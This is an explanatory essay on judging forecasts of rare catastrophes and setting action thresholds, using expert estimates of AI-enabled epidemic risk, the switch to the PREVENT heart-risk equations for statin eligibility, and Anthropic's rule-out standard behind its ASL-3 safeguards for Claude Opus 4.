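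The institute then asked how each of thirteen capabilities that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, might have by early 2026 would change the forecast. If an LLM matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high as before. The generalists gave similar answers. Even for an epidemic that only just met the definition, the extra 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

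Safeguards lowered the forecasts almost as much as capabilities raised them. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert expected a yearly risk of 1.25%. With two kinds of safeguard in place, this fell to 0.4%. In the first, AI companies keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. In the second, the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A developer can adopt only the first safeguard itself, so it should not credit its own safeguards with the whole reduction.

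Most of the panel expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats. Anyone who had relied on the 0.3% estimate because they thought the dangerous capabilities were years away would have had to switch to the 1.5% estimate almost immediately.

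### A trial that surprised the forecasters

Another group of forecasters made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices could use only the internet, while the others also had LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict, before the results came in, how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

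| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. So an AI model could match leading virologists on a test about laboratory work even though access to AI did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. The trial used models that are now old, and the forecasters expected the success rate with LLMs to rise to 11% by 2030.

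Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

That first 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. When the second group answered, AI had already passed the virology test, the condition under which the first panel's median rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. The second group's definition of an outbreak was also slightly broader because it included economic damage of $1 trillion, which should, if anything, have raised its estimate. The respondents were different people, and perhaps the test seemed less alarming once a model had passed it and no epidemic had followed. A developer looking for an expert estimate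 could have found 0.3% or 1.5%, depending on which survey it read and how literally it took the condition.

The medians also leave out most of the disagreement. In the second group's first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Other panels have given much higher estimates for related risks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Part of the gap comes from how that panel's survey defined a catastrophe. In MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports on the panel, the term could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms.

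### Five times too low, and almost free

Suppose that the true yearly risk is 1.5% and a forecaster says 0.3%. The excess Brier score is the squared difference:

(0.015 − 0.003)² = 0.000144

If the same forecaster says 45% about an election when the true probability is 50%, the excess is 0.05², or 0.0025, about 17 times the excess from the epidemic error. In a record of 200 questions, the epidemic error would worsen the average score by less than 0.000001. Moving the election forecast from 45% to 46% would improve the score by six times as much as the epidemic error worsened it.

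For a release decision, mistaking a 1.5% risk for 0.3% matters more than confusing 45% with 50%, although the Brier score ranks these errors the other way. With a threshold of 1% and a preventable loss of 100, a developer that believes the 0.3% estimate releases the model, at an average avoidable loss of 0.5. The developer would make the same mistake at any threshold between 0.3% and 1.5%, though the loss shrinks as the threshold approaches 1.5%. Confusing 45% with 50% would not change the decision at any of these thresholds, which make up only 1.2% of the range that the Brier score averages over.

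The example overstates how sensitive the score is to this error, because it uses a yearly risk for the whole world, which is much larger than the marginal risk from one release. If the true marginal risk were 0.15% and the estimate 0.03%, the estimate would still be five times too low, but the excess Brier score would be a hundred times smaller than in the example.

The logarithmic score would help with part of this problem. It penalises a forecaster by minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, the epidemic error adds an average penalty of 0.0122 and the election error adds 0.0050, which reverses their order under the Brier score. A developer that wants to compare forecasters on rare dangers therefore has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score, although no score can make up for a lack of outcomes.

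### Why the evidence takes centuries

Each year's outcome is evidence about whether 1.5% or 0.3% is the better estimate of the annual risk. A year with an epidemic is five times as likely if the risk is 1.5%, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 1.5% by 5. A year without one multiplies them by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988. It would therefore take about 133 years without an epidemic to offset the evidence from one year with an epidemic.

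If the risk really is 1.5%, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the odds is

0.015 × ln 5 + 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.997) ≈ 0.0122

About 245 independent years of observation are needed before the evidence is expected to favour the true figure by 20 to 1. That number is ln 20, or about 3.00, divided by the unrounded yearly change. Those 245 years would include three or four epidemics that each killed more than 100,000 people.

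In the meantime, the evidence will usually favour the lower estimate even if the higher one is correct. With a true annual risk of 1.5%, there is an 86% chance that a decade will pass without an epidemic. Such a decade would shift the odds slightly towards 0.3%, by a factor of about 1.13. The forecaster who said 0.3% would also have the better Brier score, because that forecast was closer to zero every year. AI developers face the same problem with their own records, since each release that causes no harm makes the lowest risk estimate look best.

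The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same for 245 years, which is unrealistic for a technology that changes every few months. Combining data from many countries or pathogens would provide more observations, but only if we assume that those countries or pathogens share a common risk.

### Borrowing a record from other questions

Because epidemics provide so few results, people judge forecasters by their accuracy on other questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, gives this some support, describing growing evidence that people who have forecast accurately in the past tend to keep doing so. But this evidence comes largely from questions that resolve within a reasonable time, and a forecaster could do very well on those while giving every rare catastrophe a probability five times too low.

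The follow-up survey provides a small test of whether forecasters with a good record on closely related questions agree more closely about outbreak risk. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who had best predicted the trial's results. These respondents' median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, slightly below everyone else's, but the middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Even the best predictors of the trial would therefore have fallen on both sides of a 0.5% threshold.

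The same thing happens with forecasters who have excellent records. *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, 2026) reports that after a laboratory technician in Siberia died of plague, the tournament-winning forecasters at Sentinel gave a 0.7% chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next year. Their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 2.0%.

AI systems now have good forecasting records as well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a summer 2026 tournament, but the margin was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate catastrophic risks, including epidemics. It cites AI's parity with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark as a reason to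 trust these estimates. Yet the four models' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), from the same institute, gives a more specific reason for caution. The researchers had LLMs forecast quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may then suddenly fall, as case numbers do in an epidemic. Each model gave a range of values, which the researchers graded with the continuous ranked probability score. On 50 simulated epidemics, the more capable models did worse (a rank correlation of −0.62). They recognised the exponential growth but extended it too far, so their upper estimates were far above what happened. On real measles data from 1,339 state-level seasons, more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse at 20 weeks, while their Brier scores hardly varied with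 capability.

This is a measured case of a familiar score missing an error in the tail, but it is limited evidence about release decisions. The models' forecasts were too high, which would lead to needless precautions rather than a wrong release. The models were also predicting the course of epidemics that had already begun, and they mostly saw unlabelled numbers. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date for COVID-19 data, the more capable models did better again, but naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation.

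Even people who forecast other subjects well have a poor record on AI. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. The virology test fits this pattern but the laboratory trial does not, so a developer can't correct for the bias by simply raising every estimate.

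### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people naturally ask who saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this is a bad way to choose forecasters, because always predicting disaster is a winning strategy when forecasts are judged only on the disasters that happened.

If the true yearly risk of an epidemic were 1.5%, we would expect about 15 epidemics in 1,000 years. Suppose one forecaster says 1.5% every year and another says 90%. If people grade them only on the 15 years with epidemics, the accurate forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.97 and the alarmist gets 0.01, where lower scores are better. Over all 1,000 years, the accurate forecaster scores about 0.015 and the alarmist about 0.80.

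Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster always made the best possible prediction, and an "extremist" added a large constant to that prediction. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, about ten times the best forecaster's 0.67. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The reversal appears when outcomes are hard to predict; if the best forecaster can predict them almost perfectly, the extremist does worse even on the extreme cases.

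In real data too, the model that best forecast US inflation and economic growth over all quarters between 1985 and 2011 did worse than a simpler one when Lerch and colleagues counted only the most extreme tenth or so of quarters.

After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists were eventually acquitted. Forecasters who expect that kind of judgment have a strong incentive to exaggerate, because they may face no penalty for a false alarm. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same incentive in ordinary businesses, where managers examine a forecast only after a problem such as strawberries selling out by midday.

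The remedy is to grade every forecast, including those for years when nothing happened. Statisticians can also use weighted scores that emphasise extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration, but Lerch and colleagues found that these were generally little better than ordinary scores at telling good forecasters from bad ones. For epidemics, grading every year means the 245-year wait returns. A developer that shortens it by grading only the forecasts for years with disasters will promote alarmists, and using a single quiet decade instead will probably lead it to promote whoever gave the lowest number.

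### Reasons to use the forecasts anyway

A developer that ignores these forecasts has to decide whether to release the model using someone's unaided sense of how dangerous it is, which may well be worse. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about its tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them far too much weight when asked to think about them. An estimate of 0.3% can therefore depend on how the question came up.

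Expressing forecasts as numbers seems to make them more accurate. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that geopolitical forecasts were less accurate when people used words such as "unlikely" or a scale with too few categories. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that precision helped especially with very rare events such as mass atrocities. The laboratory trial also gives some reason to prefer experienced forecasters to specialists relying on their expertise, since the superforecasters came much closer than the virologists. But the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single result.

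Conditional forecasts are more useful than a single overall number, because the condition can be met long before any epidemic occurs. The 2025 panel was badly wrong about when AI would match the virologists, but developers and governments could act on its forecast of what would follow as soon as o3 passed the test. The follow-up survey gave similar forecasts for future trial results. The median forecaster would put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.7% if LLMs raised the novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, and at 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A developer with a threshold of 1% could therefore decide in advance which trial result would make it hold a model back.

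However, a conditional forecast does not measure the effect of the condition. In Alexander's example, a party might win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory does not show that the victory did any harm. Similarly, a world in which AI matches top virologists probably has more capable AI in general and more people using it. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could come from those changes, and holding back one model would not prevent them.

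Another approach is to break the risk into steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that discussions of catastrophic AI risk lack concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present capabilities to a catastrophe. For an epidemic, the steps might be that someone tries to cause one, obtains a working virus, and releases it, and that the virus then spreads widely enough to kill 100,000 people. Researchers can study some of these steps within months, as Active Site did with laboratory skills. People who disagree about the overall risk can also identify the steps on which they differ.

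Multiplying the steps also multiplies their errors. If a forecaster underestimates each of the four by a third, the product is about a fifth of what it should be. A true 1.5% becomes 0.3%, though none of the four estimates would look outrageous. A forecaster can also leave out a whole route, such as an accident in a legitimate laboratory. The steps are therefore more useful for deciding what to test next than for producing a total to trust on its own.

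Some critics reject such probabilities for public policy altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction, deduction or subjective judgment, and that each requires both sides to share assumptions nobody can prove. The essay is about existential risk, which has even fewer past cases than epidemics do, and it accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A company's decision to release a model is private in that sense, although most of the people who would bear the risk are outside the company.

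The disagreement affects the decision only if the threshold lies between the two estimates. At a threshold of 0.01%, a developer should take the precaution whether the risk it prevents is 0.3% or 1.5%. At 5%, neither figure justifies it. At 1%, the two figures lead to opposite decisions, and no forecaster's record is good enough to show which figure to use.

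## Heart risk and statins: a more accurate estimate used with an old threshold

Heart attacks and strokes are common enough that a study can follow a few thousand people for ten years and count how many have one. Researchers can use these counts, which forecasters of epidemics lack, to tell which of two risk calculators is more accurate. A more accurate calculator appeared in the United States in 2023. Within a year, researchers projected that using it with the existing treatment thresholds could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over a decade.

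Doctors use these calculators to decide who should take statins, which are cheap drugs that lower cholesterol. For someone who has never had a heart attack or stroke, taking a statin is a precaution like holding back an AI model, because each has a downside now and may prevent a much larger loss later. From 2013, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommended statins for people whose ten-year risk was at least 7.5%. Some people, such as those with diabetes, qualified whatever their estimated risk. Doctors estimated the risk with the pooled cohort equations, which use a person's age, sex, race, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes.

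Those estimates were too high. According to The Hospitalist, the equations were based on population data from the 1960s and 1970s. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) reports that they overestimate risk in today's population by 40% to 80%. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which draw on data from more than 3 million adults, add kidney function and leave out race. For the same person, they usually give a risk 40% to 50% lower than the old equations do.

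*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) checked both sets of equations against MESA, a study that recruited people aged 45 to 84 in six American cities and followed them for about ten years. Of the 6,098 participants analysed, 366 had a heart attack or stroke. Across risk categories, the actual number of these events was 50% to 64% of what the old equations predicted and 81% to 115% of what PREVENT predicted. But the two sets of equations ranked people equally well. When one of two participants had an event first, both sets gave that person the higher risk about 73% of the time.

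PREVENT therefore greatly improved calibration but barely improved informativeness. The MESA results may somewhat overstate its performance, because the equations were built partly on data from MESA participants, and *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that PREVENT underestimated risk among people not taking statins.

### Fourteen million fewer recommendations

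When the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT, it said doctors could use the new estimates within the existing guidelines. In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) calculated what would happen if doctors did this and the 7.5% threshold stayed the same.

They used both sets of equations to calculate risk for 7,765 adults from a national health survey that includes physical examinations and blood tests. Among people aged 40 to 79 with no history of heart disease or stroke, the average risk fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. About 53% of them moved to a lower risk category and 0.4% moved to a higher one. Nationally, the estimated number of adults who either took a statin or qualified for one fell by 14.3 million, from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. Four people in the sample gained a recommendation, and all four had reduced kidney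 function.

Diao and colleagues then estimated how many more heart attacks and strokes would follow from the lost recommendations. Only about 40.5% of people who qualify for a statin take one, so 14.3 million fewer recommendations would mean 5.78 million fewer people on statins. The people losing their recommendation had a median ten-year risk of 5.3% on PREVENT, and the study assumed that a statin lowers a person's risk by a quarter. That gives about 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Statins also cause diabetes in about one of every hundred people treated, so 57,800 fewer people would develop it. The new equations would also make 2.6 million people ineligible for blood pressure drugs, and the combined effect of the two changes was the 107,000 extra heart attacks and strokes.

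These events are projected for a policy that no guideline had yet recommended. The projection assumes that people would follow guidelines as often as before. The main estimate is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out people who already take a statin but would not have qualified under PREVENT. Including them raises the number losing eligibility to 19.4 million.

Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024) found much the same in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, using a smaller sample from the same survey. The American College of Cardiology's *ASCVD Risk Estimates Using the PREVENT Equations* (2024) gives their result as 17.3 million adults losing eligibility, and Medical News Today reports that the number eligible fell from 45.4 million to 28.3 million.

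In *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025) studied 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The patients' average estimated risk was 7.5% under the old equations and 3.6% under PREVENT. Of the 36,430 who were not taking statins, 9,541 qualified under the old equations and 2,079 under PREVENT, a fall of 78%. The national drop, from 81.8 million to 67.5 million, is much smaller because those totals include everyone who already takes a statin or qualifies for another reason. Without them, the fall in the national survey was 74%.

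Lowering the treatment threshold would bring the number of eligible patients back up. Wright and colleagues found that 27.5% more patients would qualify at a 3% threshold than under the old rule. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Statin Eligibility According to Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk in the US*, looked for the threshold that would keep the total about the same. It was 4%, according to HCPLive's *11 million American Adults Eligible for Statin Therapy for ASCVD* (2025). About 17 million untreated adults were at or above 7.5% on the old equations, and about 17 million were at or above 4% on PREVENT. The expected benefit was also similar, with a statin cutting ten-year risk by an average of 1.9 percentage points in the first group and just under 2 in the second.

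### Why the old line stopped working

In the thousand-model example, one developer's 12% threshold happened to work with an alarmist forecaster but failed when an accurate one took over. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for such cases.

Let t* = C/L be the threshold that fits the costs. For any score s, let c(s) be the share of people with that score who go on to have a heart attack or stroke. If 5% of the people with a score of 10% have one, then c(10%) = 5%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the best decision rule using only the score is to act whenever c(s) is at least t*.

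A decision-maker can follow that rule by recalibrating the scores and using the threshold t*, or by leaving the scores alone and moving the threshold to the score at which c(s) equals t*. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also proved that both methods lead to the same decisions as long as higher scores always go with higher actual risk.

They also divide the regret, meaning the extra loss compared with someone who knew each person's true risk, into two parts:

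regret = regret from miscalibration + regret from lost information

As with forecaster C, only an error that changes the decision adds to the first part. For each person it affects, the regret is

L × |c(s) − t*|

Suppose a score reports twice each patient's true risk. Treatment costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, so the right threshold is a true risk of 5%, and people using the doubled score are right to treat at 10%. Of 1,000 patients, 600 have a true risk of 2%, 300 have 7% and 100 have 12%. The doubled score gives them 4%, 14% and 24%. Then someone corrects the score but keeps the 10% threshold.

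| | Patients treated | Cost of treatment | Expected loss among the untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled score, 10% line | 400 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Corrected score, 10% line | 100 | 500 | 3,300 | 3,800 |
| Corrected score, 5% line | 400 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 3,200 |

The corrected score matches every patient's true risk, so its excess Brier score falls from 0.00315 to zero. But the total loss rises by 600, because patients with a true risk between 5% and 10% now go untreated. These are the 300 patients at 7%, and leaving each one untreated adds a loss of (7% − 5%) × 100, or 2. Lowering the treatment threshold to 5% removes the added loss, which only restores the result that the doubled score gave with the old threshold.

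An AI developer that replaced a test that exaggerates what its models can do might also have to change its release threshold. To set the new threshold correctly, it would need to estimate c(s), the actual risk at each score s on the old test. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that adjusting a threshold therefore takes as much work as recalibrating, which requires the same estimate. Cardiologists can estimate c(s) from studies like MESA, but a developer with no record of serious harms cannot.

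### Where moving the line is not enough

A single new threshold would reproduce the old decisions only if the old equations had exaggerated everyone's risk in the same way, and they did not. In the sample that Diao and colleagues studied, PREVENT's risk estimates were on average about 53% of the old estimates for people in their forties and about 39% for people in their seventies.

With the threshold at 3%, the number of Vanderbilt patients who qualified for statins rose by 54% among women but only 5% among men, compared with the old rule. It rose by 48% among patients in their fifties and fell by 11.5% among those in their forties. It rose by a third among White patients and fell by about 5% among Black patients.

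These shifts could be improvements. If PREVENT is right about everyone, then people with equal risk now get equal treatment, and the old differences in treatment were mistakes. But its accuracy for Black adults is disputed. In the validation data that Diao and colleagues cite, the old equations overestimated risk to about the same degree for Black and White adults, with calibration slopes of 0.56 and 0.52, where 1 is ideal. PREVENT's slopes were 1.26 and 1.06. It was more accurate for both groups but underestimated risk more for Black adults, so a Black patient and a White patient who both score 5% might have actual risks of roughly 6.3% and 5.3%. But Murphy and colleagues found that PREVENT was well calibrated for Black participants in MESA. If Diao and colleagues' data are right, PREVENT improved calibration overall but made it less fair to use the same threshold for everyone.

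The second part of the regret, which comes from lost information, remains even when the calibration and the threshold are both correct, as with forecaster B.

MESA provides a real example of this because its participants had their heart arteries scanned for calcium. Among people whose estimated risk under PREVENT was 3% to 5%, 2.4% of those with no calcium had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 8.4% of those with a high calcium score. Among people whose estimated risk was below 3%, the figures were 0.9% and 7.0%. A doctor who relied on PREVENT alone and used a 5% threshold would give none of these people a statin, even though the rates in both high-calcium groups were well above 5%. The groups were fairly small (201 and 348 people), but the differences are large.

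### Whether the lost prescriptions were worth having

The projection of 107,000 extra heart attacks and strokes does not depend on whether the old threshold was right. That threshold may have been too low, in which case fewer prescriptions would be an improvement.

Wright and colleagues describe two responses to the reduction. Some people welcome it because the old equations overestimated risk, statins can cause muscle problems and diabetes, and about 78 people have to take a statin to prevent one cardiovascular event. Doctors could then concentrate on the smaller number of people at high risk, many of whom go untreated. Others point to trials that found a net benefit at ten-year risks as low as 3% to 5%, and to evidence that a 3% threshold would be cost-effective.

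The figures from Diao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the burden people would avoid by stopping statins. A statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, so L is a quarter of the loss from one such event. If the right threshold is 5%, C, the full burden of taking a statin for ten years, is 5% of that quarter, or 1.25% of the loss from one event. For the 5.78 million people who would stop taking statins, avoiding this burden is worth as much as preventing about 72,000 events. The same calculation works for other thresholds.

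| If the right threshold is | Extra heart attacks and strokes | Burden avoided, in equivalent events | Net effect of the lost prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 77,000 | 43,000 | loss of 34,000 |
| 5% | 77,000 | 72,000 | loss of 5,000 |
| 7.5% | 77,000 | 108,000 | gain of 31,000 |

The calculation assumes PREVENT's estimates are correct and covers only statins. Even so, it shows that the same 77,000 extra events could be part of a serious loss, a small one or a net gain, depending on how much weight people give to the burden of treatment.

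Diabetes accounts for some of that burden. Before counting anything else, one extra case per hundred people would justify a threshold of 2% if a case is half as bad as a heart attack or stroke, and 4% if it is equally bad. Reaching 7.5% requires giving considerable weight to muscle pain, expense and the nuisance of a daily pill, as some patients do.

The objection is right that the number of extra events cannot show that the old rule was better, but this is a poor reason to keep the 7.5% threshold. Under the old equations, that threshold selected about as many people as a 4% threshold would under PREVENT. Keeping it while switching equations would have nearly doubled the risk at which people qualify, although nobody had decided that statins were less worthwhile. Diao and colleagues note that the guidelines based 7.5% on trial results and not on the equations, so one could argue that it always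 meant a true risk of 7.5%. But they also cite analyses that found a net benefit below 7.5% and even below 5%, and they conclude that the thresholds should be reconsidered by explicitly comparing costs and benefits.

### Changing the equations and the line together

In March 2026, the two organisations replaced their cholesterol guideline, changing both the risk estimate and the threshold for treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026) announced that PREVENT would replace the pooled cohort equations. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should now recommend a statin at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and may reasonably prescribe one at 3% to 5% after discussing it with the patient. Some people aged 30 to 59 can also qualify below 3% if they have fairly high cholesterol or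 a *thirty*-year risk of at least 10%.

Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, gives three reasons for the lower thresholds. PREVENT's estimates are 40% to 50% below the old ones, a 3% threshold on PREVENT covers about as many adults as a 5% threshold did before, and trials found a net benefit at risks of 3% or higher. The first two reasons support lowering the threshold to correct for the old equations' overestimates, which makes sense only if the old decisions were roughly right. The third is about the harms and benefits of treatment, so it would apply even if the old equations had never existed.

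*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) uses survey data on 24,199 adults to separate the effect of the equations from that of the threshold. Switching to PREVENT with a 7.5% threshold would reduce the number of adults who take or qualify for a statin by 10.4 million. Lowering the threshold to 5% would bring back 7.4 million of them, for a net fall of 3.0 million. Among people aged 40 to 75, the net fall would be 5.3 million, partly offset by the addition of 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79 whom the old guideline did not cover. The offset may be worth less than it appears, because trials have found weaker benefits from statins after age 75.

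The MESA data show what happened to the people whose recommendation changed. In these data, Murphy and colleagues found that the share of people who qualified for statins based on their risk fell from 55.2% under the old equations and threshold to 50.4% under the new ones. Most of the fall came from optional inputs such as blood sugar and neighbourhood deprivation. With the basic PREVENT equations, the share fell only to 54.0%. Murphy and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier projection, which they misreport as a 14.3% decrease. The projected decrease was 14.3 million adults, or 7.6% of the adults in the survey's age range.

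Of the 506 participants who lost a statin recommendation, 25 (4.9%) had a heart attack or stroke, as did 12 (5.6%) of the 215 who gained one. The new rule therefore covers 291 fewer people, including 13 fewer who went on to have a heart attack or stroke. The change would break even at a risk threshold of 4.5% (13 divided by 291), so it was slightly for the better if the right threshold is 5% and slightly for the worse if it is 3%. MESA had too few events to distinguish 4.5% from 5%. Many participants also started taking statins during the study, so their risk without treatment would probably have been higher.

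Either way, the effect is small, as expected in theory when the threshold is adjusted along with the score. Spitz and colleagues had found that the number of people eligible for blood pressure drugs also barely changed when a 2025 guideline adopted PREVENT with an adjusted threshold.

The guideline's optional recommendations have a much larger effect. When Diao and colleagues counted everyone for whom a statin is at least reasonable, the total rose by 20.8 million, mainly because of the thirty-year rule. *More than half of U.S. adults now qualify for statins* (Gavin and Vitone, 2026) reports a similar estimate of 21.5 million from Anderson's team. This expansion depends on estimating risk over thirty years instead of ten, much more than on correcting the old equations, and the survey data contain no thirty-year outcomes to check the longer estimate against. Anderson, who served on the guideline's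 writing committee, said that no randomised trials directly support treating people for their thirty-year risk when their short-term risk is low, because such trials are expensive and would take decades.

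## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold: when uncertainty itself triggers precaution

In 2025, Anthropic had to add safeguards against people who want to build weapons unless it could show that a model was safe enough without those safeguards. Uncertainty about the risk was therefore enough to require them, even if the company had found no danger. This differs from acting on the best estimate available, as a doctor usually does when unsure of a patient's heart risk.

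Under such a rule, new evidence can change the decision by moving the risk estimate or by narrowing the uncertainty around it. When the estimated risk rises but the uncertainty shrinks, the rule can lead to fewer safeguards even though the danger looks greater.

### What Anthropic had to show

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, set a capability threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Models at the threshold required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic could release models well below it with the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

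To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to make a four-part case. It had to map the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and argue that it had missed no important ones. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its testers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, using a version of the model without safety training, because attackers might jailbreak or steal the real one. And it had to informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then judged whether the case was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

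This is a rule-out standard, but the policy specified neither a tolerable probability of harm nor how far below the threshold a model had to be. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had used tests specified in advance until October 2024 and had aimed for a sixfold buffer between its models and the threshold. It dropped the fixed tests because they might miss new dangers or be needlessly strict, and the fixed buffer because nobody knew how large it should be.

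In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic warned that under the new standard there could be a long period in which it would choose to add the safeguards because it could not rule out the risk, even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains the decision. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold for ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards, although it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It also concluded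 that settling the question takes longer as models get closer to the threshold.

The tests were only part of the reason for the stronger safeguards on Opus 4. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had already decided to put them on its next top model even if it had not established that they were necessary, because it wanted to be ready before they were required and to start finding their faults. Opus 4 is therefore a case of precaution under uncertainty but an imperfect example of the rule, since Anthropic might well have done the same without the rule.

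The precaution also had much smaller drawbacks than holding the model back. It consisted mainly of classifiers, separate AI models that read conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate requests and use a moderate amount of extra computing power. Anthropic let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model.

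Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This seems sensible, because safeguards that prevent nothing are a waste, but whether removing them is right depends on what evidence counts as showing that the model is below the threshold.

### A better study that takes the safeguards off

A hypothetical developer must use safeguards unless the upper bound on the probability of harm is below 5%. Early evidence gives a best estimate of 2% with an upper bound of 9%, so the developer uses safeguards. Then a better study gives a best estimate of 4% with an upper bound of 4.8%. Because the upper bound is now below 5%, the developer removes the safeguards, even though the estimated risk has doubled.

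Ordinary sampling can produce numbers like these. If the developer could observe the risk directly in repeated trials, one bad outcome in 50 would give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 9%. Eighty bad outcomes in 2,000 would give an estimate of 4%, with an upper limit of about 4.8%.

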